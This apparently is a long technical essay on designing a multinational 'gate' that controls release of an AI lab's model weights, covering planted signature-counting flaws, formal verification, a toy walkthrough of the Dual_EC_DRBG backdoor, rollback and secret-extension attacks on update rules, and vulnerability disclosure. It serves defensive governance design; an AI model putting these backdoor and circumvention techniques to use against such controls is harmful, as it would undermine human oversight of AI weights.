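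Programmers have made similar mistakes in real software. The Update Framework (TUF) protects software updates by requiring signatures from several keys. According to GitHub (2020), TUF's Python version counted repeated signatures from one key separately, so an attacker with a single key could reach the required number. GitHub rated the flaw critical. RustSec lists the same error in a separate TUF implementation from Amazon's cloud division. Miggo explains that a third version, written in Go, could count one key twice if it appeared under two identifiers. The Python project later introduced another counting error, which Ecosyste.ms' *Python-TUF vulnerable to incorrect threshold signature computation for new root metadata* describes as very unlikely to matter in practice.

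Outside auditors can catch this. Zellic's *Multisig ISM allows duplicated signatures* describes a program that accepted one participant's signature more than once. Its developers then fixed the flaw.

Honest programmers make this mistake so often that a state could plant it and plausibly call it an accident. The Underhanded C Contest rewards innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. In 2015 entrants had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would let a country pass off fakes as real. Linus Åkesson won with a program of only 66 lines. *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson 2016) describes the contest's aim as writing code that passes review and whose hidden behaviour looks like a bug.

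The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* noted that arms control had no standards for writing or reviewing such code.

The members could run a similar contest among themselves. Before each audit, a separate team would plant flaws in a test copy of the gate. If the auditors found only 12 of 20 planted flaws, the members would know not to rely on a clean report.

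### Proving that code meets its specification

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover all of them. For the gate, the most important statement to prove is:

if the gate opens for a request, then at least four different states have validly signed that request

The program that counts keys fails this test, because A and B can open it alone. But if the specification required only "four different keys", the proof would succeed and the flaw would remain. People still have to read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the code.

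The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools for it. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level code worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled kernel on some processors, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted on those processors. Such a proof would not help if A tampered with the processor, because the hardware would no longer behave as the proof assumes.

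Firmware is harder to verify because it interacts closely with hardware. *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026) describes work on Intel's TDX module, which would run beneath the gate on an Intel server. Researchers derived 418 verification tasks from 22 of the module's functions and tried six automatic tools on them. At least one tool solved 59% of the tasks. Many failures occurred because the tools couldn't process common firmware code, and some tools misinterpreted it without giving a warning. An auditor should therefore test a tool on code with a known answer before relying on its results.

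Correct functions can still cause problems if the host calls them in the wrong order. A second team checked eight sequences of calls, such as the one that sets up a protected virtual machine. They first proved what each function guarantees, then used those guarantees to check the whole sequence. All eight checks succeeded, but each ran past a two-hour limit when the team didn't use the guarantees. The members could verify the gate the same way, with separate proofs for checking signatures, counting states and releasing the key.

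AI is greatly reducing the work that formal verification takes. Most of the effort in a project like seL4 goes into writing the proof, and AI models can now write long proofs that a computer can check. C doesn't have to trust the model that wrote a proof, or the state that ran the model, because C can run the proof checker itself. According to Huang, Intel is exploring a more modest use, in which AI helps write the code that sets up each verification task.

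AI has also made code review easier. Even E, with no specialists, can have several models read the whole gate before every release. Unlike a checked proof, though, a model's report that it found nothing doesn't prove anything about the code. E should run the models on its own computers and use ones from different countries, since a model from A might miss a flaw that A planted. Attackers can use the same tools to keep revising a planted flaw until the models they expect E to use no longer detect it.

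### Constants that nobody can explain

A program can follow its specification and still contain a backdoor if the specification includes a badly chosen number. This was the concern about Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards institute NIST published in 2006. The standard didn't explain how the generator's two constants, P and Q, were chosen.

A toy version shows the danger. The generator keeps a secret number, s, and does two calculations in each round, keeping the remainder after division by 97:

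output = Q^s

next secret number = P^s

Let Q be 5, P be 28 and s be 7. The output is 40 and the next secret number is 77. In a full-size version, nobody could feasibly work out s from the output.

But suppose the designer first picked a private number, d = 3, and calculated P as Q^3. That is 125, which leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 97. The designer can then cube the public output, 40, to get 64,000, which leaves 77, the next secret number. This works because (Q^s)^d equals P^s. From then on, the designer can predict everything the generator produces.

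The real generator used points on an elliptic curve instead of powers, and left out 16 bits of each output. An attacker who knew d would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. If the gate used this generator to make a public nonce and then a private key, the attacker could calculate the private key from the nonce and read the shares that the key servers send.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the problem in 2007 without accusing anyone of causing it. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after press reports based on leaked documents said the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness. Nobody has publicly produced d.

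Ordinary auditing would not have settled the matter, because code that followed the standard exactly would have passed every test. Aarne and Petrie therefore want designers to justify each choice. Auditors can then reject an unexplained constant without proving that anyone meant harm.

If the gate needs a new constant, the five states can generate it together. Each contributes a random number, using the same commit-and-reveal steps as for rebuilds, and the constant is a hash of all five numbers. This is safer than hashing a sentence that A suggests, because A could try millions of sentences until one produced a number it wanted.

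### Inspecting warheads without seeing them

Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem since around 1990. A state that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads wants to prove that they are real without revealing their design. Researchers have proposed using an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or red light.

In a warhead inspection, the host must be sure that the measuring device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that its green light reflects a real measurement. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that if the host supplies both the warhead and the device, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light". In an account reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Glaser recalled that when Russian inspectors saw such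 a light in the United States in the early 2000s, one of them remarked that it proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

Both sides want to be the last to examine the device in private, because the host worries that the inspector will add a transmitter and the inspector worries that the host will add a hidden switch. The host may also refuse to let the inspector take the device away after it has measured a warhead, because it might still hold secret data.

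Britain and Norway began designing a barrier together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes exercises in 2008 and 2009 in which the two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear state that was dismantling a bomb and Britain playing the inspectors. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt. Each country built a copy of the barrier from the joint design, using modules that the host could replace on request so that the inspectors could examine the originals.

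The barrier worked each time, and the inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the declared object through the whole process. But the host had supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and the teams only pretended to check that it was authentic. They also had no way to prove that the object was the declared type of bomb.

A third exercise took place in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Norway as the inspector. The host again supplied and operated the equipment, but agreed to let the inspectors choose items at random, according to a UK government presentation (2012). Secrecy caused more trouble this time. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the host withheld building plans and wouldn't discuss how it made the containers. The inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals and detector would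 work, and left with incomplete knowledge of the site.

The two countries later tested the barrier on real plutonium. To learn which kind of code was easier to authenticate, they also wrote one version of its software in a high-level language and another in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's instructions. They still regarded the barrier as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

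### Random choice and a 1970s processor

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way around the argument over who examines the device last:

1. Both sides design the device together.
2. The host checks several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement, and at least one more to take home.
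4. The inspector takes the second device apart and compares it with the design.
5. Both sides test the first device and then use it.

The host has checked every copy, so it can accept whichever one the inspector picks. The inspector can't open the device that measures the warhead, but the host couldn't have known which copy to alter. Both sides must guard the devices until the measurement, and this can be slow and expensive. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledged that the practical details were not well understood.

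Random choice doesn't help if every copy contains the same hidden flaw. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) tried to avoid this problem by using the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. It was designed before anyone thought of using it to inspect warheads, so its designers could hardly have planted a backdoor for that purpose. It has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and enthusiasts have mapped its entire circuit.

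Their prototype is an Apple IIe home computer connected to a radiation detector. It sorts the radiation into 12 energy ranges and compares the count in each range, M, with the count from a trusted warhead, T:

score = sum of (M − T)² / T

A low score means a close match. In 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, the scores clearly separated the two. Each measurement would take two to three minutes at the count rate expected in an inspection. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for each side to check every instruction.

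The old processor still leaves some doubt, because the computer also needs two newly designed circuit boards, and Kütt and Glaser had not yet shown how an inspector could confirm that a particular 6502 was genuine. They wrote that no widely accepted barrier had emerged in almost thirty years of research.

### What carries over to software

The laboratory can copy the emphasis on simplicity. MacArthur and colleagues found that hosts and inspectors want nearly the same things from a design, including few functions, parts that anyone can inspect, and documents complete enough for an outsider to build a copy. Neither side may add a component the other doesn't understand. For the gate, this would rule out features such as remote administration, and any library the auditors haven't read.

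Five states can compare copies of a program by their hashes, so they don't need to choose one at random, though random choice remains useful for the servers and chips. They can also publish the gate's code, since its security depends on secret keys rather than a secret design.

Using old components helps less in software than in hardware. An encryption library written before the laboratory existed is unlikely to contain a flaw aimed at the gate, but attackers have had years to find its accidental flaws. A 6502 processor could count signatures slowly, but it has no trusted execution environment to protect the decryption key.

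The nuclear proposals also assume more goodwill than the laboratory can. MacArthur and colleagues exclude states that aren't committed to the agreement, and they expect a host to behave partly because it will be the inspector on the next visit. A is always the host and never inspects C, so it lacks this incentive.

Auditors also face a problem like that of proving that the object was really a bomb. They can show that the gate protects a particular encrypted file, but not that the file contains the laboratory's best model or that A has no other copy.

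### Reading secret code

Inspecting the chip maker's firmware is more like inspecting a warhead, because its owner wants inspectors to trust it without learning how to copy it. The members could combine an inspection room, cleared staff and source escrow.

The British and Norwegian exercises suggest how an inspection room might work. The host checked the inspectors' identities, took their phones and watches, and screened each inspector with a metal detector. It supplied numbered notepads and read the notes before the inspectors left. The inspectors also had a room outside the secure area where they could use their own computers and software.

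Code auditors need tools to search, compile and test the firmware inside the secure room, because only reading it on a screen would reveal little. They could bring their tools, including AI models, on disks that stay in the room afterwards. They should also see the record of past changes, which may show who added a suspicious line and what reason they gave.

When B's company checks the auditors' notes, it could suppress a finding by calling it a trade secret. The members should agree in advance on a short report that the company can't censor. It would contain the firmware's hash, a pass or fail result, and the number and severity of unresolved flaws, and auditors from at least two states would sign it. If the company disputed a failure, a larger group of cleared auditors could examine the details in the same room.

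Security clearance creates a similar problem, since B could refuse to clear the most capable auditors. Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain relied on staff cleared by the customer's government, but here the supplier's government would want a say in who is cleared. Each state could nominate more auditors than it needs and let B reject a fixed number without giving reasons.

Escrow protects the members if B later closes the room. The custodian should be outside B, and the treaty should specify when the auditors can use the deposit. The auditors should also rebuild the software from the deposit at every release. Otherwise, they might discover during a crisis that the deposit is incomplete.

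### How much scrutiny each part needs

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* defines three levels of scrutiny. Each level adds reviewers to the one before.

| Level | Who reviews the code | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's own staff | A signed endorsement of each program, in a public log |
| 2 | Chosen outsiders as well | Private access to the source code, with reproducible builds and build instructions |
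| 3 | Anyone else who wants to | Public source code |

Level 1 stops a company from later denying that it released a program, but C would still depend on reviewers who work for B's company. The gate should meet level 3. Closed firmware should meet at least level 2, with reviewers from states that have different interests. The framework counts people from competing organisations as independent reviewers because they have a motive to expose weaknesses, and rival governments have an even stronger motive.

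A proof can also replace a reviewer. The framework suggests that a developer could use cryptography to prove that secret code has certain properties without revealing the code. For example, B's company might prove that its firmware never sends keys outside the chip. C would still need to understand exactly what the proof covered and check that the chip ran the same firmware.

### Showing the code to rivals

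One objection to joint audits is that every auditor works for a government that might want to attack the system. Access to the source code makes flaws easier to find, and an auditor could report most of them but keep one secret. Some respondents to the framework's survey of public attitudes were uneasy about open code for a similar reason.

Keeping the gate's source code secret would mostly hurt C, D and E, which would be unable to find the flaws that A might exploit. It would slow A down only a little, because A has the compiled program, the machine it runs on, and the resources to study both. AI tools that analyse compiled programs make the delay even shorter.

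The objection is stronger for B's firmware, because the same code may run in millions of other computers, including B's own military systems. A flaw that C's auditor found could be far more useful outside the laboratory than inside it. B could reduce this risk by supplying a version of the firmware for the gate that leaves out features only other customers need. Auditors could also work in mixed pairs on shared, recorded screens, so that neither could easily study a flaw without the other noticing.

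Neither measure stops an auditor from remembering a flaw and staying silent. But having several teams read the same code makes silence less useful, because another team may report the flaw. If three other teams each have an independent 50% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%, so a state that kept the flaw secret would usually lose the ability to exploit it at the next audit.

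## How members approve software updates

The gate will need updates because auditors will find flaws, chip makers will retire processors and the members will want new rules. Anyone who can install a new version can change every rule the gate enforces. If three states can approve an update, they can lower the number of signatures required to release the weights from four to three, and then release them.

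The number of states that can release the weights in practice is therefore the smallest of several thresholds:

real threshold = min(signatures for a release, signatures for an update, signatures to change the update rules, shares that rebuild the key)

If these thresholds are 4, 4, 3 and 4, the real threshold is three, because three states could first reduce the number of signatures an update needs and then use an update to reduce the number a release needs.

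It is safer to require that any group able to approve a software update also be able to approve a release of the model weights. Comparing the number of votes needed for each isn't enough if some votes count more than others. In Forethought's plan, the United States holds a majority of the votes but can't release the model weights alone. If a simple majority could approve software, the United States could change that rule by itself through an update.

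### One update, step by step

Suppose C proposes version 5 of the gate, which waits seven days between approving a request and releasing the weights.

1. **Proposal.** C submits the changed source code, the new wording of the specification and a short statement of what the update does. The log records the hash of all three.
2. **Audit.** Engineers from several states examine the change and sign their findings for that exact source code.
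3. **Rebuilds.** The five states freeze the inputs, build the program separately and compare hashes.
4. **Signing.** At least four governments sign a statement containing the version number, the hashes of the program and its settings, the predicted measurements, a start date and an expiry date.
5. **Logging.** The operator adds the signed statement to the log, four witnesses sign the new tree head, and the waiting period begins.
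6. **Staged installation.** A starts version 5 on a spare server with a dummy key and dummy weights. The members send it valid and invalid requests while version 4 keeps running on the main server.
7. **Attestation.** The key servers check version 5 and release their shares to it. Once it works, A shuts down version 4, and every key server stops accepting it.

The order of these steps protects the members. If governments signed before the rebuilds, A would hold four valid signatures for a program that nobody had compared with its source code. If the key servers rejected version 4 before version 5 worked, a fault in version 5 would leave the laboratory without a gate.

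Existing software already implements parts of this sequence. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes a system for organisations that share an application on cloud machines they don't trust. Members vote to add a program's hash to a list of trusted versions, and a new machine can join only if it runs a version on the list. Members don't have to be online at the same time, because a ledger stores their signed votes. Proposals are short, structured documents that members can inspect offline. In one test with three members, two votes were enough to replace a failed machine.

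*TeeDAO* (2026) proposes a similar committee for machines with different kinds of trusted execution environment. Its shared record includes the current rules, the members and the hash of the approved code, and the committee can quarantine or remove a machine after a chip maker announces a security problem. *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (Sitouah and Bruschi, 2026) uses threshold signatures and publicly auditable programs on a blockchain to manage the code of a service that checks Italian digital identity documents. The laboratory doesn't need a blockchain, since five governments can run their own log and witnesses.

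### Separate keys for separate jobs

The Update Framework is a specification for update systems that should stay safe even if an attacker steals some of the keys. Each of its four main roles has its own keys. The framework's Python version once counted repeated signatures from one key as separate signatures.

| Role | What its keys sign | Where the keys are | Use in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
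| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for every role | Offline | The five states' keys and the update rules |
| Targets | The hashes of approved files | Offline | Approval of the gate, its settings and its firmware |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the lists of approved files | Offline | A record of which gate, settings and firmware belong together |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement identifying the latest snapshot | Online | A frequent statement of what is current |

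An automatic process has to sign the timestamp often, so the timestamp key must stay on a connected computer. This makes the key easier to steal, but a thief who took only that key couldn't approve a program. In the laboratory, the dated signatures of the log's witnesses could serve as the timestamp. Uptane, a standard for updating the computers in vehicles, uses the same four roles.

A new root file needs enough signatures under both the old list of keys and the new one. If the old list requires two signatures and the new one three, the file needs two from keys on the old list and three from keys on the new one. The first set of signatures authorises the change, and the second shows that the holders of the new keys can use them. A device that has been offline for years must fetch every root file it missed and check each against the one before.

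The framework's checks address several ways in which A could misuse genuine files:

| Attack | What A does | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Offers version 3 to a machine that has already accepted version 4 | Refuse lower version numbers |
| Freeze | Hides version 5 and keeps presenting version 4 as the latest | Let every signed statement expire |
| Mix and match | Combines the new gate with old firmware | Sign one list of the versions that belong together |
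| Fast-forward | Uses stolen keys to sign version 1,000,000, so that version 6 looks old | Delete the stored numbers after replacing the stolen keys |

The framework requires each root file's version number to be exactly one higher than the last. The laboratory could apply the same rule to the gate, which would prevent a fast-forward attack.

Version numbers protect a machine only if A can't reset the number stored on it. AI chips can store a minimum version in secure memory, as Petrie and Aarne describe. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes asking chip owners to raise this minimum when they install a fix. A would have good reason not to raise it if it wanted to exploit the flaw. The members should therefore also store the gate's minimum version on the key servers, since A can't change a number stored in C.

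The key servers check the gate only when it starts. If A never restarts version 4, the gate keeps the decryption key in memory and can continue running after the members have replaced that version. Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that expire and state the lowest version allowed to run. As with the hardware watchdog, the gate would erase its decryption key unless it received daily licences from at least four key servers. Someone can deliver the licences without an internet connection, on a disk or through a data diode (a one-way data link).

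The gate must measure time without relying on A's clock. Petrie and Aarne suggest a secure clock or a counter of processor cycles, but an operator could save up cycles by leaving the chip idle. A flaw in version 4 might also let A disable the licence check, so licences are more reliable for retiring sound versions than broken ones.

A could also restore an old copy of the gate's disk without changing the program. If the disk records which requests the gate has already carried out, an old copy would let A repeat a request. *Confidential Consortium Framework* describes a system in which a crashed machine can't resume from its own disk. It rejoins under a new identity and gets the current state from the other machines. The gate could do the same if the five key servers kept the list of completed requests.

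### Rebuilding before release

*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias et al., 2017) combines approval, rebuilding and logging in one system. A threshold of developers reads the source code and signs a hash that covers both the source and the compiled program. Independent servers called build verifiers then compile the source and compare the result with the developers' compiled program. If the two match, a larger group of witnesses checks the developers' signatures, adds the release to a public log and produces one collective signature. The collective signature is almost as short as an ordinary one, so a device with little computing power can check it easily.

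Nikitin and colleagues call the result a verified build because several parties have repeated it, whereas a reproducible build is only one that they can repeat. Each release includes the developers' list of keys, so changing the list takes the same threshold as changing the code.

CHAINIAC tolerates f faulty witnesses if there are at least 3f + 1 in total. With five witnesses, it tolerates one faulty witness and a release needs four signatures, the same number the overlap rule gave for the laboratory's log. If more than one is faulty, the log could split into two histories, although every release in either history would still need valid approvals.

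In tests with more than 100 verifiers on Debian packages, each witness spent an average of five minutes on a release, mostly rebuilding it. Computing would therefore add little time to the gate's approval process, while the audits and the governments' decisions would take much longer.

The collective signature is less useful to the laboratory, because five ordinary signatures are short enough to check and clearly show which governments approved a release. The laboratory should copy the requirement that no device accepts an update before other parties have checked and logged it. CyberScoop illustrated this using an earlier tool from the same team. If a secret court order forced Apple to sign a special update for one person's iPhone, the phone would still refuse it unless enough independent witnesses had signed too.

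*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes rebuilding packages after release, so that slow compilation doesn't delay everyone's update. This is reasonable for an ordinary Linux distribution, which can withdraw a bad package later. The gate needs CHAINIAC's order, with rebuilds before release, because A could otherwise copy the weights before the rebuilds finished.

### Rules that expire

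The gate can rely on key servers in other countries, but an AI chip in a national data centre may have nobody abroad to check it. Aarne and Petrie designed an approval scheme for this case. Each flexHEG chip contains the public keys of a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, and enforces common rules on what it may compute.

The basic scheme has three parts:

- **All approvers must sign new rules.** No group can then use the chips against one approver, and a rule takes effect only if there is real agreement about the risk.
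- **Each version expires.** The update itself specifies its lifetime, for example three months. The chip measures this with its own clock and stops working if the owner hasn't installed a newer version in time. Otherwise, an owner who disliked the new rules could simply ignore them.
- **Some fraction of the approvers can extend the current version.** Without this option, one approver could refuse to sign anything and shut down everybody's chips. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules would find this especially tempting, because its own chips would keep working.

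Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with shorter lifetimes, such as one month, so members can correct early mistakes quickly. Lifetimes could lengthen as the software matures and shorten again if AI starts to change faster than the rules. Smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver. In the laboratory, C, D and E might share a vote this way, but they would need a rule for what happens when they disagree.

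The scheme depends on hardware that doesn't exist yet. Ansari says licences for AI chips can already be used as a reporting requirement, but that enforcing them in hardware still needs research.

### Unanimity or four of five

Requiring every approver's signature gives the state that tolerates the most risk the most influence over new restrictions. For example, if the gate has no waiting period and the members are negotiating one, each state will support any period up to its own limit.

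| State | Longest waiting period it will support |
|---|---|
| A | 2 days |
| B | 7 days |
| C | 14 days |
| D | 21 days |
| E | 30 days |

The longest period the members can adopt is two days if all must agree and seven if four signatures are enough. Adding approvers cannot raise the unanimous limit, and it slows negotiations. Once a restriction is in force, however, unanimity favours the most cautious state, because that state can refuse to loosen it.

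Major states would still have strong reasons to demand a veto. Aarne and Petrie warn that under k-of-n voting, a coalition could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, or pressure a leading developer to share its technology. To block an update, a state with several votes needs:

votes needed to block = n − k + 1

Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed to block an update as n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to approve it. This is one too few. If an update needs four of five votes, a state with one vote can't block it because the other four are enough to approve it, so blocking takes two votes.

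The power to overrule a single state can also be useful, for example if that state is becoming dangerously powerful. Aarne and Petrie think governments might accept such a rule if they were unsure enough which of them it would be used against. A already knows it hosts the data centre, so it would probably ask for a veto.

A member's veto over the gate would be only a legal promise, because four key shares are enough to decrypt the weights. If E rejected a gate, the other four states could still set their own key servers to accept it. Making E's veto technically binding would require all five shares for every restart, and a power cut at one key server could then stop the laboratory. Approval by four of the five members is therefore the more practical rule for the gate. A flexHEG chip could enforce unanimity more strictly, because it checks for all five signatures itself.

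### A secret extension

Aarne and Petrie identify a weakness in allowing extensions. Suppose the five states have flexHEG chips in their national data centres, all five are approvers, and any one of them can extend the current version.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March | All five states sign version 5, which lowers the limit on the size of training runs |
| 12 March | A secretly signs an extension of version 4 until 30 June |
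| 31 March | Version 4 expires on chips that haven't received the extension |
| 1 April | The other states' chips run version 5, while one of A's data centres still runs version 4 |

A's chips accept the extension, as designed, because the signature is genuine, the date is valid and version 4 is no older than the installed version. They receive no information showing that version 5 exists. A gains 91 days under the looser limit and could sign another extension in June.

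Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder to extend a version secretly but easier for states to shut the system down. If an extension needs m of the five signatures, any m states can extend a version secretly, and any 6 − m states can block every extension.

| Signatures needed | States that can extend secretly | States that can block every extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
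| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If the members fear that A and B will collude, requiring three signatures for an extension is the only safe choice. With two, A and B could extend the old rules for themselves. With four, they could refuse both the new version and the extension until the others gave in. In a system with only three approvers, no number of required signatures prevents both problems. If an extension needs two signatures, for example, any two approvers can grant it themselves, or block it and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage as a way to secure a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

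The second remedy is attestation, in which every chip reports which version it is running. Rollback protection prevents the chip from returning to version 4 afterwards. This works for every chip that A presents, but A could claim that 500 chips had been lost in transit and install them in a secret data centre. The other states could then refuse operating licences to the missing chips, but only if the chips already required licences that A couldn't issue alone.

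The third remedy is a signing device that will not approve two versions for the same period. Each approver's private key would be inside a flexHEG processor that records what it has signed. Once A's device had signed version 5 for April to June, it would not sign an extension of version 4 for those months. If A signed the secret extension first, the device would not sign version 5, and the other states would notice the missing signature. The device could also number its signatures. If the others had seen numbers 17 and 19, they would ask A for number 18.

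This protection fails if A has a copy of the key outside the device or can restore the device's memory to an earlier point. The members would need to watch the device create its key, and they would have to decide how to replace the device if it broke. Aarne and Petrie leave the detailed design to future research. They add that proving a state did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds that state's key.

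None of the three measures is enough alone, but they fail in different ways. To get past all three, A would need two accomplices, unaccounted-for chips that could run without licences, and a way to defeat the signing devices.

The key servers that the gate depends on provide a further defence, because they can reject any extension that isn't in the transparency log, and any extension of version 4 once the log contains version 5. The same check could cover national data centres if their chips also needed regular approval from abroad.

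### The advantage of installing last

Rollback protection lets a state gain an advantage by delaying an update. If B, C, D and E install stricter rules on 1 March and can't go back, A can keep using version 4 until it expires on 31 March. Even without a secret extension, A is the only state able to carry out the larger training runs for that month.

A shorter lifetime limits the delay but requires more frequent updates. The members could also install version 5 early and have its new limit take effect everywhere on the day version 4 expires. Attestation would show beforehand whether A had installed version 5, although the others couldn't return to version 4 if A hadn't.

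The states could also update their chips in rounds. Petrie and colleagues suggest this for binding commitments, in which an owner voluntarily places its chips under rules it can't remove for a fixed time. Each state commits a small part of its chips, checks that the others have done the same and then commits more. If the five states update 10% of their chips in each round, a state that stops cooperating can be at most one round behind the others, so its advantage is limited to about a tenth of its chips. This assumes the members know how many chips each state has.

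Binding commitments can also give early warning that a state intends to leave. If a commitment ends in March and the states promise to renew it in January, a state that refuses gives the others two months to react.

### Fallback rules and rules that can only loosen

When a version expires, the chip could switch to a restrictive fallback ruleset instead of shutting down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this ruleset might allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow outside connection, as well as models the approvers have already confirmed to be safe. They compare it to a bill of rights because later rules couldn't remove these permissions.

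A good fallback would make extensions less necessary, since a failed negotiation would no longer stop hospitals or businesses from using existing models. It might also make k-of-n voting more acceptable, because a state that lost a vote could continue under the fallback. Major states would probably still object to losing access to frontier AI research indefinitely.

The gate's fallback could be to stop releasing weights but let D keep using the models it already has. Aarne and Petrie also consider having research chips stop unless every approver agrees to continue, while chips that serve users switch to the fallback.

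The fallback is difficult to choose because a permissive one allows states to do dangerous work once they let their rules expire, while a very restrictive one is hardly better than a shutdown. A permanent fallback also can't receive forced security fixes, so an owner who found a flaw in it could keep exploiting it. Aarne and Petrie expect early flexHEG chips to lack this feature because it is technically hard to build.

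The members could instead allow only updates that loosen the rules. The simplest method is to make updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Nobody would have to fear that a future majority would add surveillance or new restrictions. But the members couldn't respond to new evidence of danger or force owners to repair a flaw.

Aarne and Petrie think this might suit the period after a serious AI incident. The first rules would ban all large computations, and later versions would permit particular kinds as people learned more about them. Better algorithms could still make computations below the original limit dangerous.

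The members need the opposite limit on changes to the gate's central rule, which sets how many signatures a release requires. They might let that number rise from four to five but never fall to three. This protects against a weak release rule, although requiring five signatures would give every state a veto over releases.

In *flexHEG*, a talk about the design, Davidad wanted updates to be able to limit future updates irreversibly, so that states could make credible promises. Petrie and colleagues are more doubtful, because such limits would need a layer of software that nobody could ever change, and its developers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to apply them. They also doubt that governments with the power to set the rules would choose to restrict themselves. For limits meant to protect the chips' owners, they prefer verification and perhaps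 voluntary commitments, with no forced updates.

### Three kinds of update

A policy update changes what the members want the gate to do, a security fix makes the gate do what they already agreed, and a change to the update rules alters who can make either of those changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest setting different signature thresholds for different updates, with fewer signatures required to change a setting within an agreed range than to replace the whole system.

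The members could divide the software into a settings file, the program, and a root file containing the keys and update rules. The machines can then check which file an update changes. They can't rely on the proposer's label, because the proposer could describe any update as a security fix.

| What changes | Example | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| A setting, within its agreed range | Waiting period goes from 7 to 10 days, in a range of 7 to 30 | 3 of 5 |
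| The program, for a security fix | Gate counts states instead of keys | 4 of 5 |
| The program, for a new policy | Gate also requires a safety report | 4 of 5 |
| The root file | E replaces its signing key | 4 under the old list and 4 under the new one |

Letting three signatures approve a change to a setting is safe only if the members can accept every value in the setting's range. The required number of signatures must never be a setting that three signatures can change.

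This division would also allow quick decisions. Davidad wanted authorities to be able to update policies perhaps every ten minutes so that they could respond to an AI emergency. Ten minutes is enough time for five governments to choose a value they have already tested and approved, but not to audit and rebuild a program.

A security fix and a new policy can change the same program file, so only people can tell them apart. Auditors from at least two states that don't usually side with each other could certify that an update leaves the specification unchanged. If they disagreed, the members would treat the update as a policy change. Both kinds of update need four signatures, so the only advantage of falsely labeling a policy change as a security fix would be access to the shortened approval process for urgent repairs.

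Even honest members can disagree about whether an update corrects an error or changes policy. Suppose the gate has been counting keys instead of states, and A has used both of its keys to help reach four. Counting states corrects an obvious error under the treaty, but A could call it a new policy because A loses an advantage. The auditors should compare the change with the treaty and the approved specification, regardless of how the gate has behaved.

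Changes to the root file need extra care because requiring signatures under both the old and new key lists doesn't protect a minority. A, B, C and D could sign a new list that leaves out E, and their four signatures would satisfy both lists. The treaty should require E's consent before anyone removes or replaces its key. If E has lost the key, its government could send officials whom the other four states already know to confirm the replacement in person.

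## When a member keeps a vulnerability secret

Suppose A's engineers discover that a certain malformed request makes the gate skip counting signatures. If A reports the flaw, the members can fix it and all five are safer, but if A says nothing, it has a private way to take the weights. Unlike a state that plants a flaw, A has done nothing wrong until it decides to stay silent.

Joint audits make such discoveries more likely, because every member reads the source code. The table shows what happens if five teams search independently for one flaw.

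| Each team's chance of finding it | Nobody finds it | Exactly one team does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| 30% | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 0.6% | 99% |

The middle column matters most because a state can keep a flaw secret if no other state has found it. Such secrets are more common with mediocre audits than with very poor or very good ones.

Any member could exploit a flaw in how the gate reads requests, since all of them can submit requests. Only A could exploit a flaw that requires access to the machine, but E could find one and trade it to A.

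### How governments decide today

Many governments search for flaws in widely used software, then either tell the manufacturer or keep them for spying. In the United States, about ten departments and agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its charter in November 2017, after attackers had used lost American hacking tools against victims in the US and abroad, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. The charter favours disclosure unless the government has an overriding reason for secrecy, and lists four groups of criteria:

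- **Defence:** how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix
- **Operations:** what the flaw would let the government do, and whether it has another way to do it
- **Business:** how companies would react if they learned that the government had known
- **Allies:** how other governments would react

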